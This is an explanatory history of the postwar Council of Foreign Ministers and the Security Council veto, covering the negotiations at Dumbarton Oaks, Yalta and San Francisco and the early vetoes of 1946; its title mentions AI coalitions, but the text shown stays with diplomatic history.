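# The Council of Foreign Ministers and the Security Council veto: why the postwar machinery for great-power cooperation deadlocked, and whether coalitions of AI systems could do better

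## What the two bodies were and what they were asked to do

The victors of the Second World War created the Council of Foreign Ministers and the United Nations Security Council in 1945 to carry their cooperation into peacetime. The Council of Foreign Ministers brought together the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to prepare the peace treaties with the defeated countries of Europe. The Security Council has the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and the same five countries hold its permanent seats. In both bodies one great power could, as a rule, stop a decision of substance by refusing to agree. The ministers completed five treaties, which the governments concerned signed in February 1947, and then deadlocked over Germany. In the Security Council the obstacle was the veto, a permanent member's negative vote that defeats any decision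 except on procedure. The Soviet Union cast its first veto in February 1946 and many more in the years after.

### The alliance and its memory of 1919

Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 made Moscow and London allies, and the United States entered the war that December. The three governments had little liking for one another's politics, but by the last winter of the war they were planning together closely. When their leaders met at Yalta, in the Crimea, in February 1945, their military staffs met daily and agreed on the timing and scope of the coming attacks on Germany, according to the *Joint Communique On Crimea Conference* (Teaching American History). In the *Yalta Conference Joint Statement* (Milestone Documents), the leaders also promised to maintain their "unity of purpose and of action" in peacetime. Six months later, at Potsdam outside Berlin, they announced in their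 public report (Truman Library, 1945) that the meeting had strengthened the ties between them and would help bring "a just and enduring peace". Allies about to win a war tend to write like this, so the phrases are weak evidence of what anyone privately expected, but they do show that the new machinery was meant to continue the wartime cooperation in peacetime.

Two jobs remained once the fighting stopped: settling the war by treaty and preventing another one. The planners had a bad precedent for each.

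For the treaties, the example to avoid was the Paris conference of 1919, which produced the Treaty of Versailles with Germany. President Harry Truman presented the U.S. State Department's *Draft Proposal for the Establishment of a Council of Foreign Ministers* at the first session at Potsdam, on 17 July 1945. His covering memorandum argued that a full peace conference, if the leading powers had not prepared it first, would be slow and unwieldy, would meet in a heated atmosphere of claims and counterclaims, and might wait a long time for ratification. The department's briefing paper for the plan, *Proposal for the Establishment of a Council of Foreign Ministers*, is more candid. The department had also considered a conference of only three or four powers, but rejected it because the smaller allies would complain that the big ones were running the world. A council of five foreign ministers,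 who would call in other states when a question affected them, seemed a workable compromise. The paper also gives a tactical reason for limiting membership to the five permanent members of the Security Council, which was to keep the Soviet Union and Britain from bringing in countries that followed their lead.

The planners looked back on the League of Nations, which the Paris conference had also founded, when deciding how to keep the peace. The League had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller League Council, and Article 5 of its founding treaty required every member present to agree to most decisions of either body. Greece, one of the first four temporary members of the League Council, could therefore block a decision just as Britain could. *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, from the U.S. State Department, contains the rule and its exceptions. A majority could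 settle procedure, and the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count towards unanimity when the League Council or the Assembly reported on it under Article 15. But most disputes came up under Article 11, where members took the unanimity rule to include the parties' own votes, so a state accused of threatening the peace could block action against itself.

Unanimity was only part of the League's trouble, though. In February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan over its seizure of Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against the resolution, which passed because Article 15 did not count the votes of parties to a dispute. A month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League, and it kept Manchuria. Germany gave notice that October and Italy in 1937. The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, and the United States had never joined. In 1945 one could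 conclude from this history that too many states had held a veto, or that outvoting a great power achieved nothing if it could leave. Both conclusions shaped the design of the United Nations.

### The Council of Foreign Ministers

The Potsdam decision, recorded in section I of the U.S. State Department's *Protocol of the Proceedings of the Berlin Conference*, set up a council of five foreign ministers with its seat and a joint secretariat in London. Each minister would bring a senior deputy authorized to carry on the work in his absence. The ministers' "immediate important task" was to draw up peace treaties with Italy, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland, for submission to the United Nations, and to propose settlements of the territorial questions left open by the war in Europe. Later, they were to prepare a settlement for Germany, which had no government in 1945, for a German government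 to accept once an adequate one existed.

The American draft put the treaties with Italy, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary first. The Potsdam conference, to which France was not invited, added Finland and left Germany for later. France disliked this order. In a statement of 11 September 1945, published by the U.S. State Department, the French delegation told the other four that Germany was the essential problem of the peace, and cited a house in France that had needed rebuilding seven times.

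The foreign ministers spent much of their 18 July meeting on who would write which treaty. The *Thompson Minutes*, a U.S. State Department record of the discussion, show the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepting France's participation in the treaties with Germany and Italy but objecting to it in the others, because France had taken no part in those armistices. Anthony Eden, for Britain, thought it would be complicated to have three members for some purposes, four for some and five for others. Molotov answered that the actual situation was complicated. Eden, who had wanted France included, then proposed limiting the membership for each treaty to the countries that had signed the armistice with the state in question. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, agreed.

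This became the Potsdam formula. Only the powers that had signed a country's surrender terms would draft its peace treaty, except that France would count as a signatory for Italy although it had not signed Italy's surrender. The Press Association's *Making Peace*, a wire report of December 1945, gives the division of work that the three big powers confirmed in Moscow: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France would draft the treaty for Italy; the first three would draft those for Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary; and Britain and the Soviet Union would draft the one for Finland, with which the United States had never been at war. China had signed none of these surrenders, so all five members of the council would not draft any of its first five treaties together.

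The protocol also provided that other members would be invited when matters "directly concerning them" came up, but it did not define which matters those were. When the ministers first met, in London in September 1945, they agreed that all five could attend every meeting and join every discussion, but that non-signatories could not vote on a peace settlement, according to the U.S. State Department's record. Molotov soon withdrew his consent, and the session ended in a quarrel over the arrangement.

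The protocol's section on the ministers contains no voting rule either. It requires "common agreement" to move a meeting to another capital and agreement between the governments to add new business, but it does not let a majority pass a treaty clause over a drafting power's objection. In practice the ministers decided only what every drafting power accepted. This was an unwritten unanimity rule, meaning a rule under which nothing passes unless all the named powers agree.

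The table lists the meetings through the end of 1947. The dates for 1945 and 1946 come from the U.S. State Department's introduction to its documents on the 1946 sessions.

| Meeting | Dates | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 11 September to 2 October 1945 | The five treaties | Some decisions, slow progress, then a breakdown over who could take part |
| Moscow (three powers only) | 16 to 26 December 1945 | How to draft and conclude the five treaties; the Far East | Agreement on the stages and on who would draft what |
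| Paris, in two parts | 25 April to 16 May and 15 June to 12 July 1946 | Drafts of the five treaties | Agreement on most of the text and on calling a peace conference |
| New York | 4 November to 12 December 1946 | Remaining points in the five treaties | All five complete by 6 December |
| Moscow | 10 March to 24 April 1947 | Germany and Austria | No treaty |
| London | 25 November to 15 December 1947 | Germany and Austria | No treaty, and no date for another meeting |

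The communiqué of the first Moscow meeting, a copy of which is held by Japan's National Diet Library, describes it as one of the periodic consultations among the three foreign ministers agreed on at Yalta, so it was not strictly a session of the Council of Foreign Ministers. France and China were absent and accepted the result afterwards. The meeting did more to rescue the treaties than the London session had, because it fixed a sequence in which the ministers would draft the texts, a conference of twenty-one nations would comment, and the ministers would then finish the texts in the light of its recommendations. This was close to what Truman had asked for, a full conference prepared by the great powers. A Soviet foreign ministry telegram of 2 January 1946, which the London School of Economics has put online (LSE, 1946), rated the outcome as positive. It said that the meeting had kept up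 the three powers' wartime cooperation and that, "thanks to small concessions", Britain and the United States could now quickly recognise the governments of Romania and Bulgaria.

The ministers' deputies met more than fifty times between January and April 1946, and the ministers themselves held forty-two formal and fifteen informal meetings in Paris. The twenty-one nations then met in Paris from 29 July to 15 October, and the ministers settled the remaining issues in New York. Their two sessions on Germany in 1947 produced no comparable agreement. The ministers met again in Paris in 1949, where they agreed on ending the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but a German settlement came only in 1990. This condition is called deadlock, meaning that the body still exists but no proposal can pass and no member gives way.

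### The Security Council

The Security Council came out of a separate negotiation. In the autumn of 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted most of the plan for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, a house in Washington, but could not agree on how the Security Council should vote. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that at Yalta. Their communiqué (text from Teaching American History) called a conference at San Francisco for 25 April 1945 to write the Charter, the organisation's founding treaty.

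The Security Council of 1945 had eleven members. Five were permanent, and the General Assembly, in which every member state sits, elected the other six for two-year terms. (An amendment of 1965 raised the total to fifteen and the required votes from seven to nine.) Article 27 of the Charter governs its voting, and the original version has three clauses:

1. Each member has one vote.
2. On procedural matters, any seven votes carry a decision.
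3. On all other matters a decision also needs seven votes, and these must include the concurring votes of the permanent members. When the Security Council is trying to settle a dispute peacefully, under Chapter VI of the Charter or through a regional organisation under Article 52, a party to that dispute must abstain.

The veto comes from the phrase about concurring votes, though the word "veto" does not appear in the clause. Suppose ten members vote for a proposal and one votes against. If the matter is procedural, the proposal passes whoever the dissenter is. On any other matter, it passes if the dissenter is an elected member and fails if the dissenter is a permanent one. The duty to abstain limits this a little, since a great power that is party to a dispute cannot vote down a recommendation for settling it. The duty does not extend to enforcement, such as sanctions or military action,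 so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. Read literally, the clause would also let a permanent member block a decision by abstaining, but in practice abstentions were soon not counted as vetoes. Britain abstained when the Security Council recommended Israel for membership in March 1949, and the recommendation stood.

The reach of the veto therefore depends on what counts as procedure, which the Charter does not define. The four governments that had called the San Francisco conference issued a joint statement on the point, to which France subscribed. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a legal study of the Security Council's early voting, reproduces it in full. Under the statement, procedural matters included the rules of procedure, the choice of a president, the times and places of meetings, the creation of subsidiary bodies and invitations to states to take part in a discussion.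 No single member could prevent the Council from considering and discussing a dispute, but the veto applied to any step beyond discussion, even opening an investigation. The four governments reasoned that an investigation might begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, so the great powers had to agree before one was opened.

Members did not always agree on which questions were procedural. On 10 July 1946 Canada asked to join a discussion of atomic energy. Nine members voted in favour, one abstained, and the Soviet Union voted against, maintaining that the matter was not procedural. The president of the meeting, a Mexican, counted the request as adopted and invited the Canadian to the table. If he had accepted the Soviet view, the Soviet vote would have been a veto. Under the joint statement, deciding whether a question was procedural would itself need the concurring votes of the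 permanent members. A permanent member could therefore use one veto to have a question classed as non-procedural and a second to defeat it, which became known as the double veto.

The four governments defended this arrangement by comparing it with the League's. Every member of the League Council had been able to block a decision of substance, while only five members of the Security Council could do so alone. The governments argued that the permanent members were getting no new right and that the elected members kept a collective check. The five great powers needed two more votes to reach seven, so five of the six elected members could together block any decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument was made by governments that would hold the veto to states without one. It also leaves out how often each kind of blocking was likely to happen.

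Four explanations of the deadlock have had serious defenders. Supporters of the veto hold that it worked as intended, since a Security Council that could outvote a great power would either have lost that power as a member or drifted into war with it. Critics of the veto, beginning with smaller states at San Francisco, blame its design, which let one government stop what nearly all the others wanted. Some historians of the Council of Foreign Ministers blame the tactics and misjudgements of a few men who might have reached a settlement if they had handled one another better. Others think that neither different rules nor better diplomacy could have changed much, because the Soviet Union and the Western powers wanted incompatible things, above all in Germany.

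## Why the veto's defenders thought it indispensable

Supporters of the veto base their case on military power. In 1945 only a handful of states could wage a large war, and no international body could stop an aggressor unless those states supplied the troops, ships and aircraft. None of them was likely to supply forces for an action it had voted against. President Franklin Roosevelt assumed this well before anyone had drafted a charter, and the veto emerged from three years of bargaining over how far to apply the idea.

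### Roosevelt's policemen

In May 1942 Roosevelt told Molotov that after the war the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China should police the world. They would keep their weapons, stop other states from rearming, and together put down anyone who broke the peace. He gave Stalin a fuller version at Tehran on 29 November 1943. An assembly of all member states would discuss issues and make recommendations, an executive committee of about ten would handle matters such as food and health, and the "four policemen" would deal at once with any sudden threat.

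When Stalin asked whether the executive committee could make decisions that bound the nations of the world, Roosevelt doubted that Congress would accept being bound by such a body. Stalin also supposed that the plan might mean American troops in Europe, and Roosevelt answered that he had ships and aircraft in mind, with Britain and the Soviet Union providing the land armies. So even Roosevelt, who had devised the scheme, was reserving the decision about when American soldiers would fight. He also had no proposal for what to do if one of the policemen was the aggressor, and the next year's talks stalled over this problem.

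### A vote in one's own case

At Dumbarton Oaks, in August and September 1944, Edward Stettinius, the American under secretary of state, negotiated with Sir Alexander Cadogan, the senior official of the British Foreign Office, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Gromyko took the idea of the great powers as policemen literally. According to a progress report published by the U.S. State Department, he asked for explicit authority to use the great powers' forces alone against an aggressor.

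All three delegations wanted the great powers to be unanimous before anyone used force, but they disagreed about whether a great power should vote on a dispute to which it was a party. The British thought no state should. The Soviet side wanted permanent members to keep their vote, and therefore their veto, on everything except procedure, and it did not count as procedural the question of whether a dispute could be considered. As Stettinius (1944) explained in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt*, the Americans had arrived with a paper that left the matter to a special procedure still to be worked out, and had then, on instructions, sided with the British.

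Roosevelt tried to charm Gromyko, whom Stettinius brought to the president's White House bedroom on the morning of 8 September. According to *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*, Roosevelt explained that in America a husband and wife in trouble could each state their case but never vote on it, and he traced the principle back to the founding fathers. He also warned that the Soviet proposal would have a hard time in the Senate. Gromyko took this gracefully and asked how he might explain the American position at home. He had already indicated that he could give way on everything except voting. Roosevelt then cabled Stalin and had the husband-and-wife comparison included in the message.

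In *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, Stalin (1944) replied on 14 September that the four powers had to be unanimous on all questions, "including those which directly relate to one of these nations". Anything else, he argued, would undo the agreement reached at Tehran. He added that unanimity presupposed that the four did not suspect one another, and that the Soviet Union could not ignore "certain absurd prejudices" against it.

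Those last two remarks make a decent argument together, though they seem to conflict. A unanimity rule would do little harm if the four trusted one another, and if they did not, the power the others trusted least would need it most. Stalin could point to the League's expulsion of the Soviet Union, and he could expect few friends on a council of eleven. When the Security Council first met, in January 1946, Poland was the only other member he could rely on to vote with him.

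By 21 September the American group had to choose between pressing on and adjourning. Stettinius listed their worries in a memorandum that day. A public failure might damage wartime military cooperation with the Soviet Union. An open debate might commit each government too firmly to accept a compromise later. Delay might give American isolationists time to organise, and a compromise might offend the small states. He recommended adjourning and leaving the question to the heads of government, who might build on a formula the delegations had sketched on 13 September. The four governments published their proposals in October without the voting rule. Time's *The Rights of Big Nations* soon explained the omission to American readers, and described as realistic the Soviet belief that a major power should always have a vote on everything.

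### The bargain at Yalta

On 5 December 1944 Roosevelt sent Stalin and Churchill a compromise under which a great power would lose its vote on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes but keep its veto over enforcement. The British had accepted this Yalta formula by the middle of January, and Stettinius, now secretary of state, read it out at Yalta on 6 February 1945. *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, a collection of American conference papers under the meetings' code name, contains the text, which is close to that of the Charter's Article 27.

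Four days earlier Stettinius had made the case for the proposal to Roosevelt in a note reprinted in *America at war! (1941–)*, another compilation of wartime papers. He argued that it protected the unity of the great powers as far as any formula could, because enforcement would need all their votes, but that Latin American and other small states would be disillusioned if one power could veto discussion. *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* also records further arguments that the Americans had ready for the conference itself. They held that the world would learn of any quarrel between the great powers whatever the voting rules were, that the General Assembly could discuss it in any case, and that letting the Security Council do so would show that the great powers had confidence in one another.

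Stalin said he had not had time to study the December proposal. In the American diplomat Charles Bohlen's minutes, he appears less worried about small states than about the three powers falling out after the men in the room had gone, perhaps in ten years' time. He again brought up how Britain and France had turned the League against his country in 1939. Churchill gave the example of China demanding Hong Kong back. Britain could not vote on how to settle the matter peacefully, but it could veto any attempt to compel it. The formula therefore protected a great power from coercion, though not from embarrassment. Molotov accepted it the next day, and in the same speech asked for General Assembly seats for two or three Soviet republics.

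In his note of 2 February, Stettinius described the exception for parties to a dispute as covering "discussion", but in the formula it covers decisions about peaceful settlement, such as recommending terms. This confusion caused trouble later. The formula left open whether discussing a dispute counted as procedure, and so whether a permanent member, party to the dispute or not, could stop the others from discussing it. Stettinius thought his speech had settled this. In a June message to his ambassador in Moscow, Grew (1945), *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*, he pointed to two paragraphs on full discussion in that speech and recalled that the Soviet side had accepted it the following day. Moscow had accepted at least the formula, but interpreted it in its own way.

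### Where the chain of events begins

The San Francisco committee on the Security Council discussed the veto on 17 May 1945. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable home from two Australian ministers, reports that New Zealand called the meaning of the Yalta formula far from clear and asked the four sponsoring governments which decisions it covered. Only Cadogan answered. Speaking for himself, he said that the veto did not apply to inquiring into a dispute or investigating it. He made no concession on the use of force, according to *On Veto Issue*, a press report of the same debate in Papers Past. The committee then sent the sponsors a questionnaire.

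Cadogan's reading did not last two weeks. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1945) complained at the end of May that Britain had retreated step by step, and that the veto now extended to sending out commissions of inquiry. In a second cable, Forde and Evatt reported that on the evening of 1 June Gromyko, on new instructions from Moscow, had told the other great powers that the veto also applied to discussing and considering a dispute.

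On 4 June Stettinius told Gromyko that Roosevelt had accepted a veto on enforcement but never one on discussion, according to notes published by the U.S. State Department. The Soviet side argued that discussion could itself have serious consequences. The point had some merit, because a public debate about whether a government is threatening the peace can harden everyone's position before anybody has investigated. The other four permanent members used the same reasoning to justify a veto on investigations, so they and Moscow were arguing about whether the danger began with discussion or with investigation.

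Harry Hopkins, formerly Roosevelt's closest adviser, was then in Moscow on a mission for Truman, mostly about Poland. Time reported that month that Truman asked him to raise the veto with Stalin before leaving. They met on the evening of 6 June. Bohlen, the interpreter, noted that no one seemed to have explained the issue to Stalin. Stalin discussed it with Molotov, called it insignificant and accepted the American position.

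How much Stalin conceded is debatable. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) show Stettinius urging his colleagues to play down the Russians' "diplomatic defeat", and Senator Tom Connally replying that neither side had won a decisive victory. Connally then read out a Soviet message: "You have convinced us and we agreed." A New York Times correspondent, quoted in Papers Past's *Veto on Discussion*, thought the settlement fell short of what the Americans had first wanted. The Spectator (1945) gave Hopkins much of the credit, but noted that the veto on investigation remained. Stalin had dropped a claim that none of the other great powers supported and kept every means of stopping action against the Soviet Union.

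Historians date the joint statement that followed to either 7 or 8 June, and the delegation's minutes show why. Gromyko announced the Soviet acceptance on 7 June at a meeting of the five powers that ended at 4:15 p.m. The five met again that evening and added the word "further" to the third paragraph. The Americans planned to give the text to the committee's drafting group the next morning, and the press had it by 9 June.

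The United Nations reprints the statement in its study of Article 27. Besides making the comparison with the League, the four governments described in detail a "chain of events" that an investigation could start. The investigation might mean hearing witnesses or sending a commission, and might make matters worse. The Security Council would then have to decide whether the dispute endangered peace. If it did, the Council would be obliged to do more, and could draw back only by failing in its duty. The argument rested on a simpler claim, that no permanent member could be expected to take on a duty to act in so serious a matter on a decision it had opposed.

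The simpler claim is hard to answer. The chain-of-events argument is weaker, because a permanent member could let an investigation run and still veto sanctions. The best defense of the governments' position is that a veto cast after a finding of guilt does much more damage, both to the power that casts it and to the body that made the finding. But that is a reason to spare great powers embarrassment, which the Yalta formula had not promised to do. Cadogan had also thought, three weeks earlier, that inquiries could go ahead without a veto.

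The same statement produced the double veto, in reply to a questionnaire item about who would decide whether a matter was procedural. The four governments expected the Charter to make the classification plain in nearly every important case. They kept the decision under the veto because otherwise any seven members could call sanctions a matter of procedure, which would make the veto worthless.

The Soviet Union used a double veto in May 1948 to stop Chile's proposal for a subcommittee that would hear evidence about the Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. Later presidents of the Security Council were less accommodating. In September 1950 the Nationalist Chinese delegate claimed that his vote had defeated an invitation to the Communist government in Beijing, but the president ruled that it had not. In 1959 another president treated the creation of a subcommittee on Laos as procedural over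 a Soviet objection. No permanent member has succeeded in using a double veto since. Governments outside the five had never accepted the statement as binding, so a president who disregarded it was not clearly breaking the law.

### The Americans' own veto

American papers suggest that the veto was not a Russian demand which the West put up with, although the quarrel over whether it could block discussion left that impression. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* for February 1945 records that, in the week after Yalta, officials were already asking whether they were allowed to tell the public that the voting formula was an American proposal. It also records Stettinius commenting on a telegram that had called the formula "the compromise".

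The veto's defenders had partly domestic reasons. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which had rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the League with it, in 1919 and 1920. Many senators had feared that a foreign majority could send Americans to war. Truman wrote in his memoirs that the civil and military experts had all favoured the veto, and that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate". Truman had reason to defend his own treaty, but his remark fits what the two senators in the delegation said in private.

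At the meeting of 8 June, Connally was relaxed about a clause on expelling members because the United States could veto its own expulsion. He observed that the small states had no such protection and were wary of the clause. Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy and an isolationist before the war, opposed letting members withdraw if they disliked an amendment to the Charter. He argued that the United States would never need this right because no amendment could pass against its will, so only other countries could use it. Both men treated the veto as an ordinary American asset. Their support mattered in the Senate, which approved the Charter in July by 89 votes to 2.

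That same morning Connally said he would tell the small powers that the United States considered the agreed wording essential if it was to join. When he did, according to Francis Wilcox, an adviser to the delegation, he tore up a copy of the Charter in the committee. Connally told the delegates they could go home and say that they had defeated the veto, but asked what they would answer when people said, "Where is the Charter?"

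The threat settled the vote, and the small states' amendments failed. It is less clear whether the threat was true. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), a law article, argues that the veto might have been different, and points out that the delegates argued at length about its scope and which states should hold it. The record supports the article on scope. Britain and the United States had been ready at Dumbarton Oaks to deny a great power a vote in its own case, Cadogan thought investigations could do without a veto, and Stalin gave up the veto on discussion in one evening. There is much less room for doubt about the veto on the use of force. Stalin never wavered, Roosevelt had told him at Tehran that Congress would not be bound, and the British, whose rule against voting in one's own case was the closest alternative, had dropped it for enforcement by January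 1945.

The case for the veto also persuaded some people in countries that had none. New Zealand had led the attack on it in committee, but *The Veto* (1945), an editorial published on 13 June in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, defended the formula. It argued that the League's unanimity rule had led to paralysis, that a simple majority would not work, and that Soviet history made Moscow's insistence understandable.

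### A blocked vote as the rule working

The negotiators wanted the veto for their own governments. Inis Claude, an American political scientist, later put the argument for it in general terms in *Swords into Plowshares* (1956) and *Power and International Relations* (1962). He argued that the founders had planned for the possibility that the wartime friendship would end, and he rejected the common story that they had naively expected it to last and that the Cold War then wrecked their plan. In his view, they meant the Security Council to act together against smaller aggressors and to do nothing when a great power was determined to resist.

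Inis Claude compared the veto to a fuse. A blown fuse cuts off the current, which is annoying but better than letting the house burn down. Outvoting a great power does not make a majority stronger than that power, and trying to enforce the decision may start a world war. On this view, a Security Council that does nothing is better than one that a majority can use to start such a war. When a great power casts a veto, the other members learn, before they have committed themselves, that the action they want will meet serious resistance.

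A calculation, which is not Claude's, shows how the argument depends on the likelihood and scale of a war. Suppose the majority would gain *B* if a great power backed down under coercion, and lose *W* in the war that would follow if it did not. If the power backs down with probability *q*, coercion is worth trying only if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. If the loss would be a hundred times the gain, *q* has to be above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Few governments could have been that sure Stalin would back down, so a flat rule against trying looks sensible.

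The same calculation gives little support to a veto when no war is in prospect. Vetoing a new member or a commission of inquiry does not prevent a catastrophe, because hardly anyone would fight over either. A defender of such vetoes can rely on the weakest part of the 1945 statement, the chain-of-events argument that small decisions lead to large ones. Claude's defence is strong when the veto blocks enforcement against a great power, and gets weaker the further the veto extends beyond that, including when it protects a great power's friends.

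His account also predicts that no great power will leave the UN, since none has to fear what the others might vote. So far none of the five has left, whereas three great powers left the League. The Soviet Union came closest when it began boycotting the Security Council in January 1950, but it returned that August, after the other members had used its absence to back South Korea. This is decent evidence for his account, though the veto may not be the only reason the five have stayed. Nuclear weapons gave them other reasons to keep talking, and a state gives up little by belonging to a body that cannot hurt it.

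The second prediction is that the Security Council will never take enforcement action against a permanent member. It never has, but the veto guarantees that, so the record doesn't show whether trying would have been as dangerous as Claude thought. The Korean War comes closest to testing that. The Security Council recommended military help for the South while the Soviet Union was absent, and a force under American command went in. By the end of 1950 that force was fighting Communist China, a great power outside the United Nations, and Soviet pilots were secretly flying against it. The war killed millions but stayed in Korea, which suggests that a fight with a great power need not become a world war, though nobody in 1950 could have been confident of that.

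Defenders of the veto have acknowledged that it leaves a state attacked by a great power without help from the Security Council, as happened to Hungary in 1956 and Ukraine in 2022. Stettinius conceded this in July 1945, when he asked the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to approve the Charter. He said that if one of the five permanent members became an aggressor, a major war would follow whatever the voting rules were, and that the Charter gave the great powers no strength they did not already have. For that case the Charter offers only Article 51, which preserves the right of states to defend themselves and one another until the Security Council acts. Twelve governments, including three permanent members, relied on that article when they signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949.

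## Why its critics expected the veto to paralyse the United Nations

Most of the governments at San Francisco had no veto and no prospect of getting one. By the third week of May 1945, according to an Associated Press report in Papers Past, the small nations had given up hope of taking the veto on the use of force away from the five great powers. They turned to the veto's use in the earlier stages of a dispute, when the Security Council would still be looking for a peaceful settlement. Their leader was Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister and a former High Court judge. At the end of the conference the New York Times, which Dee quotes in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, called him "the most brilliant and effective voice of the Small Powers".

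### Evatt's case

Evatt conceded more to the great powers than his reputation suggests. On 17 May he told the committee on the Security Council that a veto on sanctions might be necessary, because the great powers had to stay together whenever the use of force was being considered. But he found no satisfactory argument for a veto on mediation, inquiry or proposed terms.

If two small countries quarrelled over a border and both wanted the Security Council's help, the Yalta formula would let a great power with no part in the quarrel block that help, even if the other ten members agreed to it. A great power that was a party to the quarrel would have no veto. The usual defence of the veto, which concerns the use of force, has little bearing on this case because sending a mediator requires no fighting.

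Evatt had two further complaints, which he and Forde reported home. A great power could veto enforcement by a regional organisation even when it was not a party to the dispute. It could also veto any amendment to the Charter, so the great powers would hold their privilege, as Evatt put it, "in perpetuity".

Fourteen countries backed him in the debate, among them Canada, Belgium, Mexico, Brazil, Egypt and New Zealand. The four sponsoring governments opposed him, with support from Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Norway and the two Soviet republics that had their own seats. South Africa and France said they would accept the formula to keep the great powers united, although France had proposed amendments that would have limited the veto to decisions and exempted recommendations.

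The next day the committee set up a subcommittee to find out what the formula meant. The Soviet delegate suggested that the other members put their questions to the sponsors in writing. The Australians drafted fifteen, which grew into a list of twenty-two that went to the sponsors on 22 May. The list covered the powers of peaceful settlement one at a time, with questions about whether a single permanent member could block each. The sponsors replied in June with a joint statement that dealt separately with only one question, and their answer to it produced the double veto.

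In May, Evatt answered Cadogan's narrower reading of the veto by telling the committee that, on a strict interpretation, the veto covered the whole chapter on peaceful settlement. Three weeks later the sponsors agreed with him, except that they did not apply the veto to discussion.

It was less clear whether their statement bound anyone. Sol Bloom, a congressman in the American delegation, asked on 26 May whether it would commit the United States for all time, and Stettinius said it would. Bloom objected that four powers had written it and a majority could override them. According to U.S. State Department minutes, Leo Pasvolsky, the department's chief planner for the United Nations, presumed the committee would include the statement in its report as its own interpretation. The Australians published a statement on 10 June disputing the sponsors' legal interpretation, so that governments could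 keep contesting it after the Charter came into force.

### The votes of 12 and 13 June

Ben Chifley, Australia's acting prime minister, worried that his foreign minister, Evatt, would wreck the conference. In *Evatt to Chifley*, a cable of 11 June, Evatt (1945) reassured him that the amendment to free peaceful settlement from the veto would certainly fail, because it needed two-thirds of the votes cast and most countries would yield "under great pressure". He still wanted the vote, to take the protest as far as possible without endangering the Charter.

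The committee voted late on 12 June. Ten countries voted for the amendment, twenty voted against, fifteen abstained and five were absent. The ten included New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba. Evatt called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval". This was an overstatement, since the amendment lost by two to one, but the abstentions gave his claim some support. Belgium, Canada and India had all declared support for his general position and then abstained. If all fifteen abstainers had voted for the amendment, the 25 to 20 majority could have embarrassed the great powers, but it would still have fallen short of the two-thirds needed.

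On 13 June the committee approved the Yalta formula itself by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions and three absences. Colombia and Cuba voted against it. So most delegations that disliked the veto would not vote against a charter that contained it, as Connally had counted on when he tore up his copy.

The critics left San Francisco predicting that the great powers would use the veto mostly on matters unrelated to going to war, and that nobody would be able to correct the rule, because any permanent member could also block a change to it.

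### The first veto, and a case without one

The first veto came on 16 February 1946, a month after the Security Council first met. Syria and Lebanon had asked for the removal of British and French troops left over from the war. The United States proposed a mild resolution expressing confidence that the troops would leave as soon as practicable and that the parties would negotiate the withdrawal. Britain and France did not vote because they were parties to the dispute. Seven members voted in favour, Poland abstained, and Andrei Vyshinsky voted against for the Soviet Union because he wanted stronger wording.

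Britain and France announced that they would act as if the resolution had passed, and their troops left Syria that April and Lebanon by the end of the year. It is hard to see what harm this veto did or what Vyshinsky gained by it. Stalin defended the veto as protection against a hostile majority, but Vyshinsky had used it to defeat a resolution addressed to two Western governments, arguing that it was too gentle with them.

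The dispute over Iran mattered much more, and the Soviet Union was the accused. British and Soviet troops had occupied the country in 1941 and had promised by treaty to leave within six months of the end of the war, which meant by 2 March 1946. The Soviet troops stayed, and Iran complained. Gromyko tried to keep the complaint off the agenda on 26 March, but only Poland voted with him. The next day the other members refused to postpone the matter until 10 April, and he walked out.

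Moscow and Tehran then announced an agreement that the troops would leave by early May, and in April Iran withdrew its complaint. Gromyko argued that the Security Council had nothing left to discuss. A French proposal to drop the matter failed on 23 April by eight votes to three, with only the Soviet Union and Poland joining France. The other members suspected that Iran had acted under pressure and kept the case on the agenda until they knew the troops had gone. The Soviet Union withdrew them in May.

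No one could veto any of this, because the agenda is a procedural matter. In his June 1945 talk with Hopkins, Stalin had given up his claim to a veto on discussion, a veto that would have been very useful to him ten months later. Historians still argue over how much the public debate contributed to the troops' withdrawal, since Stalin also had the promise of an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament rejected in 1947. But the critics could take some comfort from the case, because the Security Council had gone on discussing it against a great power's wishes.

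### Spain and the double veto

In April 1946 Poland asked the Security Council to call on all members to break off relations with Francisco Franco's government in Spain, which had come to power with help from Hitler and Mussolini. A subcommittee under Evatt concluded that Franco's Spain was a potential danger to peace but not yet an actual one, and proposed that the General Assembly recommend the break. Britain doubted that the Charter allowed even this, since it forbids the United Nations to intervene in a country's domestic affairs. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported that on 18 June the American delegate supported the subcommittee's resolution but intended to abstain on a British amendment. Gromyko vetoed the resolution because he thought it too weak and wanted the Security Council to act itself.

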